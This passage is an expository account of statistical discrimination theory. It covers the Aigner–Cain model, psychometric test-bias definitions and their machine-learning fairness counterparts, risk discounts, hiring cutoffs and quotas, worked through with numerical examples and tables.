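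Aigner and Cain came closest to the objectors when they considered groups with unequal averages. Suppose poorer schooling had lowered the average ability of group B to 90, and the test had a reliability of 0.8 for both groups. By equation 6, B workers with an ability of 110 would earn 106 on average, and equally able A workers 108. The gap of 2 would be the same at every level of ability, so no B workers would gain to offset the others' loss. Yet each group's average pay would equal its average ability, so there would be no group discrimination by Aigner and Cain's definition. They called the inequality between equally able workers "profoundly disturbing" and thought it was perhaps what the economists in their footnote had in mind. The only consolation they offered was that employers learn more about workers over time, which raises the reliability and narrows the gap. They also acknowledged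 that paying people their expected productivity is not necessarily good social policy.

### The same dispute among test psychologists

Psychologists had been arguing over the same choice since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 put employment and admissions tests under scrutiny. In *Test Bias*, a report that led to a better-known 1968 article, Cleary (1966) called a test biased for a subgroup if it consistently predicted that subgroup's performance too high or too low. She compared Black and white students' scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) with their grades at three integrated colleges. The lines for predicting grades from scores did not differ significantly between the groups at the two eastern colleges. They did at the southwestern one, where the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

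If the lines differ, the remedy under this definition is a separate line for each group, which is what employers use in the Aigner–Cain model. Cleary's definition therefore leads to the same-prediction standard. Her evidence came from students already admitted to three colleges, and three colleges are too few to settle how the test worked elsewhere.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that one must judge the use of a test as well as its predictions. He proposed that an institution should accept a share of each group proportional to the share that would succeed. If 50 percent of one group and 80 percent of another would succeed, their acceptance rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80.

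Cole went further in *Bias in Selection* (1973), proposing that people who would succeed should have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group. This is the same-ability standard for a yes-or-no decision, except that it treats everyone above the pass mark alike instead of comparing people at each level of ability. Her invented example has 100 places, 100 minority applicants and 400 majority applicants. The same line predicts performance from scores in both groups, but average scores and performance are lower in the minority group. About 31 percent of the minority applicants and 50 percent of the majority applicants would succeed.

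| Rule for filling the 100 places | Minority applicants accepted | Majority applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike's proportional rule | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole's equal chances for those who would succeed | 16.4% | 20.9% |

Both groups have the same prediction line here, so accepting the applicants with the highest predictions gives equal treatment to applicants with equal scores or equal predictions. But applicants who would succeed have about a 10 percent chance of acceptance in the minority group and a 37 percent chance in the majority group. Under Cole's rule, the chance is 32 percent in both groups.

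Cole objected mainly to the treatment of groups whose performance a test predicts badly, like group B. When places are scarce, members of such a group need a higher score to reach the same prediction, although one might expect an institution to become more lenient as its uncertainty grows. Cole held that the institution should make up for its poor predictor by accepting more people from the group. In her examples, this moderately lowered the share of accepted applicants who succeeded. In the case where the choice of rule mattered most, that share fell from 88 to 81 percent when her rule replaced one that favours applicants with the best chance of success. An employer in a competitive market might not be able to absorb such a drop, but Cole had chiefly colleges and public institutions in mind.

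The rule that Cole replaced in that comparison goes back to Robert Guion, who wrote in 1966 that unfair discrimination occurs when people with equal probabilities of success on a job have unequal probabilities of getting it. Guion's rule can differ from the same-prediction standard. Suppose success means an ability of at least 110. At a predicted ability of 116, an A worker has a 91 percent chance of success and a B worker has an 80 percent chance, because the prediction for the B worker is less certain.

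Aigner and Cain knew this literature through Linn's review article, *Fair Test Use in Selection* (1973). They cite it for their premise that tests are less reliable for Black workers, although the studies it reviewed concerned the SAT and college grades rather than jobs. It also introduced them to the work by Thorndike that gave them the idea for their model with a minimum score. They continued to judge employers' behavior by predicted productivity, which was close to Cleary's position, and did not adopt Cole's.

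Richard Darlington, meanwhile, tried to express the rival definitions as correlations between group, score and performance. He showed in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the groups perform equally well on average. In the running example, groups A and B have the same average score and the same average ability, so group membership has zero correlation with both, and the test passes all of Darlington's criteria. Yet able B workers still earn less than equally able A workers, because the groups differ in how closely scores follow ability, which his correlations do not measure.

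Thorndike thought that fairness to individuals with equal predictions and fairness to groups "will always be in conflict". Hutchinson and Mitchell report that work on mathematical definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped soon after a journal devoted an issue to the subject in March 1976. By then, Linn and others were arguing that each definition reflects its own values, and that statistics cannot be used to choose between those values.

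### The same standards in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers rediscovered most of these definitions after 2010, when they began to ask whether risk scores treat groups fairly. Hutchinson and Mitchell match the older definitions to the newer ones. Cole's rule, which requires an equal true positive rate in each group, is identical to what Moritz Hardt and colleagues named equality of opportunity in 2016. Linn described, but did not endorse, the rule now called predictive parity, under which accepted applicants succeed at the same rate in each group. Hutchinson and Mitchell know of no modern counterpart to Thorndike's proportional rule.

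The two broader categories are sufficiency and separation. Sufficiency means that outcomes do not depend on group among people with the same model score, so it belongs with the same-prediction standard. Separation means that model scores do not depend on group among people with the same true outcome, so it belongs with the same-ability standard. The same-score standard corresponds to a group-blind rule, which restricts the information a model uses rather than the statistical properties of its results.

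A risk score is a prediction, so its counterpart in the Aigner–Cain model is predicted ability, and the test score is one of the inputs. Predicted ability is calibrated because A workers and B workers with a prediction of 116 both have an average ability of 116. It does not strictly meet sufficiency, because ability varies more among those B workers than among those A workers. Raw test scores meet the same-ability standard on average but do not meet separation, because B workers' scores scatter twice as widely around their ability.

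Hutchinson and Mitchell also describe a condition that both fields had largely overlooked, converse calibration, which requires the errors in a group's scores to average zero at each level of true performance. Predicted ability fails this condition. By Equation 6, its average error is 2 points for A workers with an ability of 110 and 5 points for equally able B workers. Raw test scores satisfy the condition but are not calibrated, since B workers who score 120 have an average ability of 110. Only a perfect test would be both calibrated and converse calibrated. Computer scientists later proved a related conflict between calibration and equal error rates for risk scores.

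## When the test is less reliable for one group

If employers pay predicted ability, and the test has a reliability of 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B, the groups have different pay lines:

Group A: pay = 20 + 0.8y

Group B: pay = 50 + 0.5y

Both lines give 100 at a score of 100, so they cross there. At higher scores an A worker earns more than a B worker with the same score, and at lower scores the B worker earns more.

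To find a group's average pay, put its average score into its pay line. Test errors average zero, so the average score equals the average ability, α, and average pay is

(1 − γ)α + γα = α

Reliability cancels out, so both groups earn 100 on average whichever group has the more reliable test. Aigner and Cain drew the steeper line first for Black workers, as Phelps had assumed, and then for white workers, and found no group discrimination in either case.

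Pay still varies more in group A, as the predictions do. About 13 percent of A workers earn more than 110, compared with about 8 percent of B workers, and the same percentages earn less than 90. Someone would therefore suspect discrimination against group B if they looked only at the best-paid workers, and against group A if they looked only at the worst-paid.

With competition and accurate employers, a difference in reliability can produce a gap in average pay only if employers care about something besides a worker's expected output, some workers have no job or a different kind of job, or ability depends on how employers pay for it.

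### Why Aigner and Cain reversed Phelps's premise

Before relaxing any condition, Aigner and Cain had to decide for which group the test is less reliable. Phelps had assumed that scores reveal more about Black workers. Aigner and Cain found this premise "unappealing" and gave two kinds of evidence for the opposite.

Aigner and Cain drew their evidence on reliability from Linn's review of studies of the Scholastic Aptitude Test and college grades, and from studies of wages. If scores were more reliable for Black workers, their pay would rise faster with the score, so the white advantage would shrink as the score rose and eventually reverse. Aigner and Cain treated years of schooling or experience as the score and found the opposite in the studies they cited. Finis Welch reported that schooling had raised earnings less for Black workers than for white workers, at least among men. Randall Weiss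 agreed, and also found that achievement tests predicted earnings better for white men than for Black men. Robert Hall estimated that wages rose less with age for Black men and for women than for white men.

The wage evidence is weaker than it looks, because a less reliable indicator is only one possible cause of a flatter pay line. Black pupils may have attended schools that taught them less in a year, or prejudiced employers may have kept educated Black workers out of the jobs where education pays most. Aigner and Cain also admit that they relied throughout on wages as a measure of productivity, which is a problem for a theory of why pay departs from productivity. The evidence on grades avoids this problem.

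A flatter line could also come from a narrower spread of ability, even if the tests were equally accurate. Aigner and Cain assumed equal spreads, but noted that one could argue for a difference in either direction. Barriers might narrow the range of ability among Black workers by keeping some from reaching their potential, while growing up in more uniform conditions might narrow it among white workers. Their premise was therefore a judgement about which assumption was more plausible.

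### The risk discount

In their first model of a pay gap, Aigner and Cain dropped the condition that employers care only about expected output. Their employers also dislike uncertainty. They took the mathematical form from Michael Parkin, who had used it to study the portfolios of financial firms. The employer's satisfaction from a worker of ability q is

U(q) = a − b·exp(−cq)

where b and c are positive. Satisfaction rises with ability, but each extra point adds less than the one before, so a shortfall hurts more than an equal surplus pleases. The constant c sets how strong this effect is. With c = 0.2, an employer would value a worker who is equally likely to have an ability of 90 or 110 no more highly than a worker whose ability is certain to be 93.4.

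Now suppose the employer sees a score y. Among workers with that score, ability is normally distributed around the prediction q̂ with variance Var(q|y). For a normal quantity, the average of exp(−cq) is exp(−cq̂ + (c²/2)Var(q|y)), so the employer's expected satisfaction is

E[U|y] = a − b·exp(−c[q̂ − (c/2)Var(q|y)])

This rises whenever the part in square brackets rises. The employer therefore ranks workers by

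q̂ − k·Var(q|y), with k = c/2

The deduction k·Var(q|y) is the risk discount, R. Because Var(q|y) is the same at every score, R lowers a group's whole pay line without changing its slope.

In the running example, the remaining variance is 20 for group A and 50 for group B. With k = 0.1, the discounts are 2 and 5, so average pay is 98 for A and 95 for B.

| Score | A, no discount | B, no discount | A, with discount | B, with discount |
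|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 84 | 90 | 82 | 85 |
| 90 | 92 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| 120 | 116 | 110 | 114 | 105 |

The crossing point moves from 100 down to 90. About a quarter of group B scores below 90, where B workers still earn more than A workers with the same score. Aigner and Cain had not seen this pattern in any data. A stronger dislike of uncertainty would move the crossing point further down. If k were 0.4, it would be 60, but B workers would earn 80 on average for work worth 100.

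The size of the gap is a harder problem. Even a gap of 10 percent, the low end of the range Aigner and Cain had in mind, requires a k of about 0.31 in the example, with discounts of about 6 and 16. An employer this cautious would put a value of 91.1 on the worker who is equally likely to have an ability of 90 or 110, hardly more than on someone certain to have an ability of 90.

The discount depends on the remaining variance, not on reliability. In the earlier example based on Phelps's assumptions, the remaining variance is 80 in the group with the *more* reliable test and 50 in the other. With k = 0.1, the first group earns 92 on average and the second earns 95. If Phelps had assumed that employers dislike uncertainty, his model would therefore have produced a gap in average pay between equally able groups without reversing his premise about tests.

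Whether the discount counts as discrimination depends on how productivity is defined. B workers produce 100 on average, as A workers do, but earn 3 less. Aigner and Cain call this economic discrimination, although it comes from inadequate tests rather than dislike of B workers. They accept that someone could disagree by counting the information in a worker's score as part of the worker's productivity, or by measuring productivity by the employer's satisfaction. Cain later thought the answer might depend on how fair the testing system is and how much it would cost to change. This would distinguish an employer who pays 3 less because nobody has bothered to write a suitable test from one who does so because no test could be reliable enough.

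### Why the discount is probably small

Aigner and Cain gave three reasons to doubt that employers would deduct much. All three concern markets with many employers, which the derivation leaves out.

Large firms can insure themselves against errors in predicting workers' output. Suppose an employer uses a B worker's score to predict an output of 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the prediction errors are independent, a firm with 100 such workers expects a total output of 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 71, which is less than 1 percent of the total. In a perfect capital market, small firms could also buy this protection by pooling their risks.

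Aigner and Cain's utility function does not produce this result by itself, because a single owner who bore the whole risk of 100 workers would still deduct 5 per worker. The discount shrinks when owners share the risk. If 100 equal shareholders own the firm, each one's share of output has an expected value of 100 and a variance of 0.5, and the discount falls to 0.05 per worker.

Employers also differ in how much they dislike uncertainty. An employer with k = 0.02 would deduct 1 for a B worker and could offer an average B worker 97 when other employers offer 95. The least cautious employers would bid up the pay of B workers, just as the least prejudiced employers do in Becker's theory, a parallel Aigner and Cain draw themselves. Their model is therefore open to the same objection as Becker's, and his reply about the cost of expanding a firm applies here too.

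Finally, a large discount would create a market for better tests. Aigner and Cain point out that test developers already wrote tests in foreign workers' native languages, and could find ways to communicate more clearly with members of minority groups. In the example, giving each B worker four independent tests instead of one would cut the discount from 5 to 2. Somebody gains from buying the three extra tests if they cost less than the 3 points of pay they would add, so the gap should not stay much larger than the cost of closing it. By this argument, small gaps can last indefinitely because closing them would cost more than it would gain.

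Cain added that better testing of minority workers may be a public good, which private employers would undersupply, and noted the government's large role in educating, certifying and licensing workers. He also described a cheaper remedy that needs no test, in which workers who know their own ability offer to work for low pay during a trial period, show what they can do and earn more afterwards. He granted that this might fail where firms assign new workers to fixed career tracks, and that some readers might not find trial periods realistic at all.

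### Laboratory tests of the discount

It is hard to find wage data on two groups that have the same average productivity and differ only in its spread, so Dickinson and Oaxaca (2009) created such groups in a laboratory. In *Statistical Discrimination in Labor Markets*, they tested whether employers offer lower wages when a worker's output is riskier but no lower on average.

In each of seven sessions, five participants acted as employers and ten as workers. An employer could hire one worker per round and bargained over the wage. After the hiring, the experimenters drew the worker's output from a bingo cage instead of assigning any work, and paid the employer a dollar per unit. Dickinson and Oaxaca used four sets of possible outputs, all with an average of 3.

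| Possible outputs | Variance | Chance of less than 3 | Change in wage, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 0% | (comparison) |
| 1 to 5, with a 60% chance of 3 | 1 | 20% | −2.9 (not significant) |
| 1 to 5, all equally likely | 2 | 40% | −7.8 |
| 2 or 4, equally likely | 1 | 50% | −11.5 |

Wages averaged about 65 cents when output was certain, so the largest fall was substantial. But wages were lowest when the variance was 1, not 2. When Dickinson and Oaxaca estimated the effects separately, the chance of below-average output lowered wages and the variance had no effect. They interpret this as loss aversion, meaning that employers treat the profit they expect as a reference point and strongly dislike falling short of it.

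This result gives the Aigner–Cain discount little support, even though wages fell. In a normal distribution, half the workers with a given score produce less than predicted, however large the variance, so an employer who cared only about the chance of a shortfall would treat groups A and B alike. The result should also be treated with caution, because Dickinson and Oaxaca had not thought of loss aversion when they designed the experiment. Male employers paid significantly less in all three risky cases than when output was certain, but female employers did not in any of them, and Dickinson and Oaxaca had no explanation for the difference.

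This experiment had only one kind of worker on the market at a time. In a follow-up, *Wages, Employment, and Statistical Discrimination* (Dickinson and Oaxaca, 2012), two groups of five workers competed for the same five jobs, wearing badges that showed their group. The experimenters reshuffled the badges every round so that good negotiators did not stay in one group. This time variance affected wages, and the chance of below-average output had no detectable effect. In the cleanest comparison, the two groups had the same range of outputs and the same chance of a shortfall, but variances of 2 and 3.2. Workers in the higher-variance group earned about 23 cents less, on wages that averaged a little over a dollar. The estimate was slightly less than twice its standard error, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

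Riskier workers did not always do worse overall. In two other comparisons, the group with the higher variance earned less when hired but was about 6 percentage points more likely to get a job. Some employers seem to have hired riskier workers because their wages were lower. A study of employed workers' wages alone would then overstate how much the risk cost them. In the cleanest comparison, however, the two groups were equally likely to find work. When two groups differed only in the range of possible outputs, the one with the wider range was less likely to get a job, but its wages were not significantly different.

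Both experiments suggest that people who hire one worker at a time sometimes pay less when they are more uncertain about a worker, though the uncertainty is not always the kind that Aigner and Cain's formula measures. Neither experiment bears on the argument about insurance, since no employer could spread the risk over a large workforce or share it with other owners.

### Spence's signals

Michael Spence had already offered another explanation of how equally able groups could fare differently. In his theory, employers reward a signal such as schooling because abler workers can acquire it at lower cost. Suppose able workers produce 120 and others 80, schooling adds nothing to output, and a year of it costs an able worker 4 and a less able worker 8. If employers pay 120 to anyone with enough years of schooling and 80 to everyone else, any requirement between 5 and 10 years is worthwhile only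 for able workers, so experience confirms the employers' beliefs.

The theory doesn't determine the schooling requirement within that range, so it could be 5 years for group A and 9 for group B. Able workers in both groups earn 120, but after the cost of schooling, A workers keep 100 and B workers keep 84.

Aigner and Cain doubted that this could last. An able B worker could offer to work for 118 after only 5 years of schooling. The employer would gain 2, the worker would keep 98 instead of 84, and less able workers would not make the same offer because they would keep only 78. Such deals should continue until both groups face the same requirement. Cain similarly argued that trial periods would end this kind of discrimination if they cost B workers no more than schooling costs A workers. The argument requires that workers know their own ability and employers agree to make exceptions. Aigner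 and Cain noted that economists were still developing variations of Spence's model, and advised withholding final judgement.

### Jobs that reward different abilities

Uncertainty about workers' ability can cost employers money even if they are not risk-averse. Aigner and Cain listed mistakes in assigning workers to jobs among the reasons uncertainty might be costly, but their equation includes these mistakes only as part of a constant discount. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1982), in *A model of employment outcomes*, made the assignment of workers part of production. By Cain's account, output in their model depends on how well a worker's ability matches the job, so placing someone too high or too low reduces output, and better information raises expected output. Cain found this explanation more convincing than risk aversion.

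Suppose the employers in the running example also have a second type of job. A worker of ability q produces q in the ordinary job and 2q − 110 in the second. A worker with an ability of 110 produces the same amount in both. Someone with an ability of 120 produces 120 in the ordinary job and 130 in the second, while someone with an ability of 90 produces 90 and 70. Employers see only predicted ability, so they assign workers to the second job when their predicted ability is above 110.

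Moving such a worker to the second job adds q̂ − 110 to expected output. About 13 percent of A workers have predictions above 110, and moving them adds 4.5 each on average, which raises the group's average output by about 0.6. In group B, about 8 percent have predictions above 110, and moving them adds 3.2 each on average, raising the group's average output by about 0.3. If pay equals expected output, average pay is about 100.6 in group A and 100.3 in group B, even though employers are indifferent to risk and the groups are equally able.

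The difference comes from able B workers whom the test fails to identify. An A worker and a B worker, each with an ability of 120, might both score 118. The employer predicts an ability of 114.4 for the A worker and chooses the second job, where the worker produces 130. The employer predicts only 109 for the B worker, who stays in the ordinary job and produces 120.

Expected output as a function of predicted ability now bends upward at 110. With a single job it is a straight line, so the gains from high predictions exactly offset the losses from low ones. Once the line bends, a wider spread of predictions raises average output, and group A's predictions are spread more widely because its test is more reliable.

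This gap does not fit Aigner and Cain's definition of group discrimination neatly. They used "ability", "productivity" and "skill" interchangeably, which is harmless when everyone has the same job. Here the two groups have equal ability but unequal output, and each group's average pay equals its average output. The gap therefore counts as discrimination if pay is compared with ability, but not if it is compared with output. B workers could reasonably argue that their output is lower only because employers cannot tell where to place them.

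The gap is also small. If the second job were worth 2q − 100, which would make it suit everyone with above-average ability, average pay would be about 103.6 for the group with the more reliable test and 102.8 for the other. To produce a 10 percent gap with these reliabilities, an extra point of ability would have to be worth more than twenty times as much in the second job as in the ordinary one. The mechanism might matter in occupations where a few outstanding people account for most of the value, but it is unlikely to explain gaps across a whole economy.

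### When neither group's signals are better

In *A Characterization of "Phelpsian" Statistical Discrimination* (2018, published in a journal in 2021), Chambers and Echenique studied the general conditions under which groups with the same skills can earn different average pay. In their model, a firm sees a signal about a worker, assigns the worker to the best task and pays the expected revenue. Skills need not be ranked from low to high, because workers may suit different tasks.

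Their example has three types of worker, equally common in both groups. The firm has two tasks. Type 1 workers produce 1 in the first task and nothing in the second. Types 2 and 3 produce nothing in the first, but in the second type 2 produces 0.5 and type 3 produces 3. In group A, signals identify the type 1 workers but do not distinguish type 2 from type 3. In group B, they identify the type 3 workers but do not distinguish type 1 from type 2.

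For group A, the firm puts the identified third in the first task, where they each produce 1, and everyone else in the second, where they average 1.75. Average pay is 1.5. For group B, the firm puts the identified third in the second task, where they each produce 3. The others do best in the first task, where half of them produce 1 each and the rest produce nothing, for an average of 0.5. Average pay is about 1.33.

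Signals reveal different things about the two groups, and neither group has better signals overall. This firm happens to benefit more from what it learns about group A. If types 1 and 3 swapped roles in the firm's tasks, the averages would swap too, and group B would earn more. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* reports that Chambers and Echenique called the focus on informativeness in Phelps and in Aigner and Cain "misleading" for this reason.

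Their main theorem gives the condition under which no firm could pay two equally skilled groups differently on average, which is that each mix of skills can arise from only one mix of signals. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* concludes from this that whenever equally skilled groups differ at all in what their signals reveal, some firm would pay them differently on average. Onuchic, who co-wrote that paper, calls the theorem "dismal" in her survey.

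The theorem covers every conceivable firm, including firms with very unusual sets of tasks, so it shows that a gap is possible but not that it is large or common. A firm that has only the ordinary job in the running example still pays groups A and B the same on average.

The reply also defends part of the older view, using a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. In Blackwell's sense, one source of information is better than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second. In the running example, an employer could make A's scores as poor as B's by adding a random error with a variance of 75. When one group's signals are worse in this sense, that group never earns more on average at any firm, and earns less at some. When neither group's signals are better in this sense, as in Chambers and Echenique's example, each group does better at some firms and worse at others.

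In the basic model of the 1977 paper, a group's average pay does not depend on how reliable the test is. Aigner and Cain get a gap in average pay only by adding an assumption, either that employers dislike uncertainty or that they hire nobody below a minimum score. Economists now often cite the paper, however, for the finding that a group earns more on average if its observable characteristics are more informative about its skill. *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026), for instance, cites it for this finding and describes it as the result that the literature emphasizes most. Escudé and colleagues also show why the gap requires an added assumption. If employers know the true distribution of skill, better information raises average pay only by improving the assignment of workers to tasks, so it has no effect on average pay in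 a firm with a single task.

### Training that employers cannot see

The test's reliability can also affect workers' ability. In *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, Lundberg and Startz (1983) model workers who choose how much to invest in their skills. As Cain explains it, employers who see only an imperfect measure of ability pay less than the full value of an improvement in skill, so workers invest too little. The shortfall is larger in the group with the less reliable measure.

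In the running example, a worker who gains one point of ability through training scores one point higher on average. Pay then rises by γ, which is 0.8 for an A worker and 0.5 for a B worker. It rises by less than the full point because employers put some weight on the group mean, which no individual worker can noticeably change.

Suppose raising ability by x points costs any worker x²/20, so that the next point costs x/10. Workers train until the next point costs as much as it adds to their pay. A workers therefore train until x/10 = 0.8, gaining 8 points, and B workers train until x/10 = 0.5, gaining 5. Everyone in a group gains the same number of points, so the spread of ability and the test's reliability in each group do not change, but average ability and average pay rise to 108 in group A and 105 in group B. If employers could see ability perfectly, everyone would gain 10 points.

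Employers here are right about both groups. B workers earn 3 less and produce 3 less, so an economist who compared pay with productivity would find nothing wrong. Under Aigner and Cain's definition, the problem would lie in training. But B workers trained less because of how the labour market would reward them, so their lower output is not an independent explanation of their lower pay. Cain's caution about women's lower rate of work applies here too.

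The loss is smaller than the pay gap because B workers also spend less on training. After subtracting the cost of training, A workers gain 4.8 and B workers gain 3.75, while the best possible gain is 5. Suppose the law required one pay line for everyone, with the slope that best predicts output for the two groups together, about 0.62. All workers would then train by about 6.2 points. The gap in ability and average pay would disappear, and the average gain from training would fall only from 4.28 to 4.26. With other numbers, the average gain could fall by more or rise. Employers would have a reason to evade the rule, since separate lines would still predict each worker's output more accurately.

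The outcome resembles that of Arrow's theory, but the cause is different. In Arrow's theory, a change in employers' beliefs could move the worse-off group to the better outcome, whereas here a change in beliefs alone would not last. If employers came to expect an average ability of 108 in group B, B workers would still gain only 0.5 from each point of training, so they would still train by 5 points and their average ability would fall short of 108. Only a better measure of their ability, or a different pay rule, would lead them to train more.

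Lundberg and Startz conclude that workers invest too little, whereas workers in Spence's theory tend to invest too much. Cain traces the difference to their assumptions. In Spence's theory, schooling costs abler workers less and may do nothing except signal ability, while training in Lundberg and Startz's model costs everyone the same and raises output. Cain suggests that a mixture of the two could produce the right amount of investment.

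He raised the same objection to both models: employers can learn cheaply about workers by watching them do the job. If an employer discovers a B worker's ability within a year, training pays off almost fully over a forty-year career, so there is almost no reason to train less. The objection is weaker if the first job determines which later jobs a worker can get, or if other employers cannot see what the current one has learned.

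## Hiring cutoffs and who clears them

In the basic model, every worker has a job. A B worker with a score of 80 earns 90, 6 more than an A worker with the same score, and gains like this make up for what B workers lose at high scores. If employers turn low scorers away, B workers no longer get these gains but still earn less than A workers at high scores. In *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market* (1978), Borjas and Goldberg credited Aigner and Cain with the objection that if firms hire every applicant, as Phelps assumed, equally productive groups have equal expected wages.

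If an employer can lower pay to match a worker's predicted ability, it has no reason to turn anyone away, since a worker with a predicted ability of 70 is worth hiring at a wage of 70. A hiring cutoff makes sense only if something keeps pay from falling that far, such as a legal minimum wage or a fixed salary for the post. Colleges also need a cutoff, because they have no wage to lower for weaker applicants.

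### The selection-truncation model

Aigner and Cain called their second model of a pay gap the "selection-truncation model". In this model, employers don't mind uncertainty and aren't prejudiced against either group. They hire only from the upper end of the score distribution, where they predict higher productivity for A workers than for B workers with the same scores. They would prefer B workers at low scores, but they hire nobody with those scores.

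Aigner and Cain illustrated the model with an extreme case, in which the test measures ability perfectly for white workers and not at all for Black workers. In the running example, group A's reliability is 1 and group B's is 0. They also assumed a legal minimum wage equal to the average worker's productivity, here 100, and admitted that this was unrealistic. Every A worker's prediction then equals that worker's ability, so employers hire the better half of group A, who earn 108 on average. Every B worker's prediction is 100, the same as the minimum wage. Because hiring and mistakes both have costs, employers hire no B workers, although half of them are as able as the A workers who have jobs.

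The result depends heavily on how high the minimum wage is. If it were 98 and hiring cost less than 2 per worker, employers would hire every B worker and at most 58 percent of A workers. This is why Aigner and Cain said that selection had to come from the upper end of the distribution.

Aigner and Cain thought the model had "greater relevance" to college admissions than to the labour market, where it might be "at least suggestive". It fits best with theories where wages stay rigid for a long time, such as Thurow's theory of "job competition", in which workers compete for jobs with set wages instead of offering to work for less.

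### The share of each group that passes

For less extreme cases, the share of a group that passes a cutoff follows from the spread of its predictions. These are normally distributed around the group mean α with a standard deviation of σ√γ, where σ is the standard deviation of ability. In the running example, σ is 10, so σ√γ is 8.9 for group A and 7.1 for group B. A cutoff c therefore lies (c − α)/(σ√γ) standard deviations above the mean prediction. If Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean, then

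share accepted = 1 − Φ((c − α)/(σ√γ))

A cutoff of 110 is 1.12 standard deviations above the mean for group A and 1.41 for group B. Under the formula, 13.2 percent of A workers and 7.9 percent of B workers clear it.

| Cutoff on predicted ability | Share of each group with ability above it | A accepted | B accepted | Score an A worker needs | Score a B worker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 97.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 75 | 60 |
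| 90 | 84.1% | 86.8% | 92.1% | 87.5 | 80 |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 110 | 15.9% | 13.2% | 7.9% | 112.5 | 120 |
| 120 | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 125 | 140 |

When the cutoff is above the average, fewer workers pass than have the ability to meet it, and the shortfall is larger in group B. A workers are 1.7 times as likely as B workers to pass a cutoff of 110, and more than five times as likely to pass one of 120. When the cutoff is below the average, B workers are more likely to pass, because an employer who knows little about them predicts that nearly all of them are close to average, and therefore above the cutoff. The share of truly able applicants who pass, known as the true positive rate, is a separate quantity that matters a great deal for risk scores.

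Employers pay the workers they hire a wage equal to their predicted ability. At a cutoff of 110, this wage averages 114.5 for A workers and 113.2 for B workers, and at a cutoff of 90, it averages 102.2 and 101.1. Employed B workers earn less on average at every cutoff because their predictions are less spread out, but they also produce less by the same amount. Aigner and Cain see discrimination in this outcome, but it is apparent only when one considers that the two groups as a whole are equally able.

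If workers without a job earn nothing, average earnings across all members of a group, including those without jobs, are 15.1 for group A and 8.9 for group B at a cutoff of 110. At a cutoff of 90, they are 88.7 and 93.2. An ordinary minimum wage is well below what the average worker produces, so on these assumptions it would leave a larger share of group A out of work. The model explains who gets into selective jobs and colleges better than it explains who is unemployed.

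### When testing costs money

Employers also have to pay for tests, and a group whose members rarely pass is expensive to recruit from. Arrow had used this to explain a pay gap between groups with different shares of qualified workers. Borjas and Goldberg showed that a gap can arise even if the shares are equal, provided that the test treats the groups differently. In their model, applicants are either qualified or unqualified, the test gives only a pass or a fail, and firms hire everyone who passes. Competition sets each group's wage so that testing one more applicant just pays for itself:

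wage = average output of those who pass − (cost of a test ÷ share who pass)

Aigner and Cain give two examples in which each group has four applicants, two of them qualified. To calculate wages, suppose that a qualified worker produces 120, an unqualified worker produces 80, and a test costs 5.

| | Who passes | Average output of those hired | Testing cost per hire | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier test for B: group A | Both qualified applicants | 120 | 10 | 110 |
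| Noisier test for B: group B | One qualified, one unqualified | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Stricter test for B: group A | Both qualified, one unqualified | 106.7 | 6.7 | 100 |
| Stricter test for B: group B | One qualified | 120 | 20 | 100 |

The noisier test has the effect that Aigner and Cain described, and the whole wage gap comes from the lower output of the B workers hired. The stricter test has the same correlation with being qualified in both groups, 0.58, but fewer B applicants pass. Wages are then equal, so an economist who compared them would find nothing wrong, even though the B workers hired produce 13 more than the A workers. Borjas and Goldberg concluded that the observed wage gap can understate discrimination when the test is stricter for one group, and overstate it when the workers hired from that group are less productive.

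Both effects work against group B in the running example if the cutoff is 110. Suppose a test costs 1 and employers recover the cost from the wages of the people they hire. They test 7.6 A workers for each A worker they hire, and 12.7 B workers for each B worker they hire. Testing costs per hire therefore differ by 5.1, about four times the 1.3 difference in output. Even a low cost per test can matter when few people pass.

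### The same cutoff on the raw score

All of this assumes that employers correct scores for noise, using a separate line for each group. Suppose instead that an employer accepts everyone who scores at least 115, regardless of group. Group B's scores vary more because they contain more error, so 14.4 percent of group B pass, compared with 9.0 percent of group A. Those accepted have an average ability of about 111 in group B and 116 in group A, because more of the high scores in group B are due to luck.

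A noisier test can therefore keep B workers out or let too many of them in, depending on how the employer uses the score. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* for two groups with the same distribution of ability but different amounts of error in their scores. A selector who accepts fewer than half of all applicants takes a larger share of the group with noisier scores if they ignore the difference in error, and a larger share of the other group if they correct for it. Both results reverse if the selector accepts more than half.

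They had in mind both people who don't know that their judgements are less accurate for some applicants and people who know but refuse to use group membership. One of their examples is a recruiter who judges applicants from schools in their own country more accurately than those from abroad.

If the groups are the same size, switching from selection by score to selection by predicted ability, while accepting the same number of applicants, swaps the two groups' acceptance rates. The standard deviation of scores is σ/√γ and that of predictions is σ√γ, so the group with the wider spread of scores has the narrower spread of predictions, by the same ratio. A cutoff of 115 on scores accepts 9.0 percent of group A and 14.4 percent of group B, or 11.7 percent of all applicants. An employer who accepts the same number by predicted ability needs a cutoff of about 109.5, and takes 14.4 percent of group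 A and 9.0 percent of group B.

### What quotas do to quality

Quotas can raise the average ability of the people selected, contrary to the usual objection that they lower it. Emelianov and colleagues proved this for a selector who ignores the difference in noise between the groups' scores. Compared with selecting the highest scores, requiring equal acceptance rates always raises average ability, unless exactly half of the applicants get in, in which case nothing changes. The four-fifths rule from US guidelines on employee selection, which requires the lower acceptance rate to be at least 80 percent of the higher one, never lowers average ability.

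The running example shows why. Each rule below fills the same number of places.

| Rule | A accepted | B accepted | Average ability of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 9.0% | 14.4% | 113.1 |
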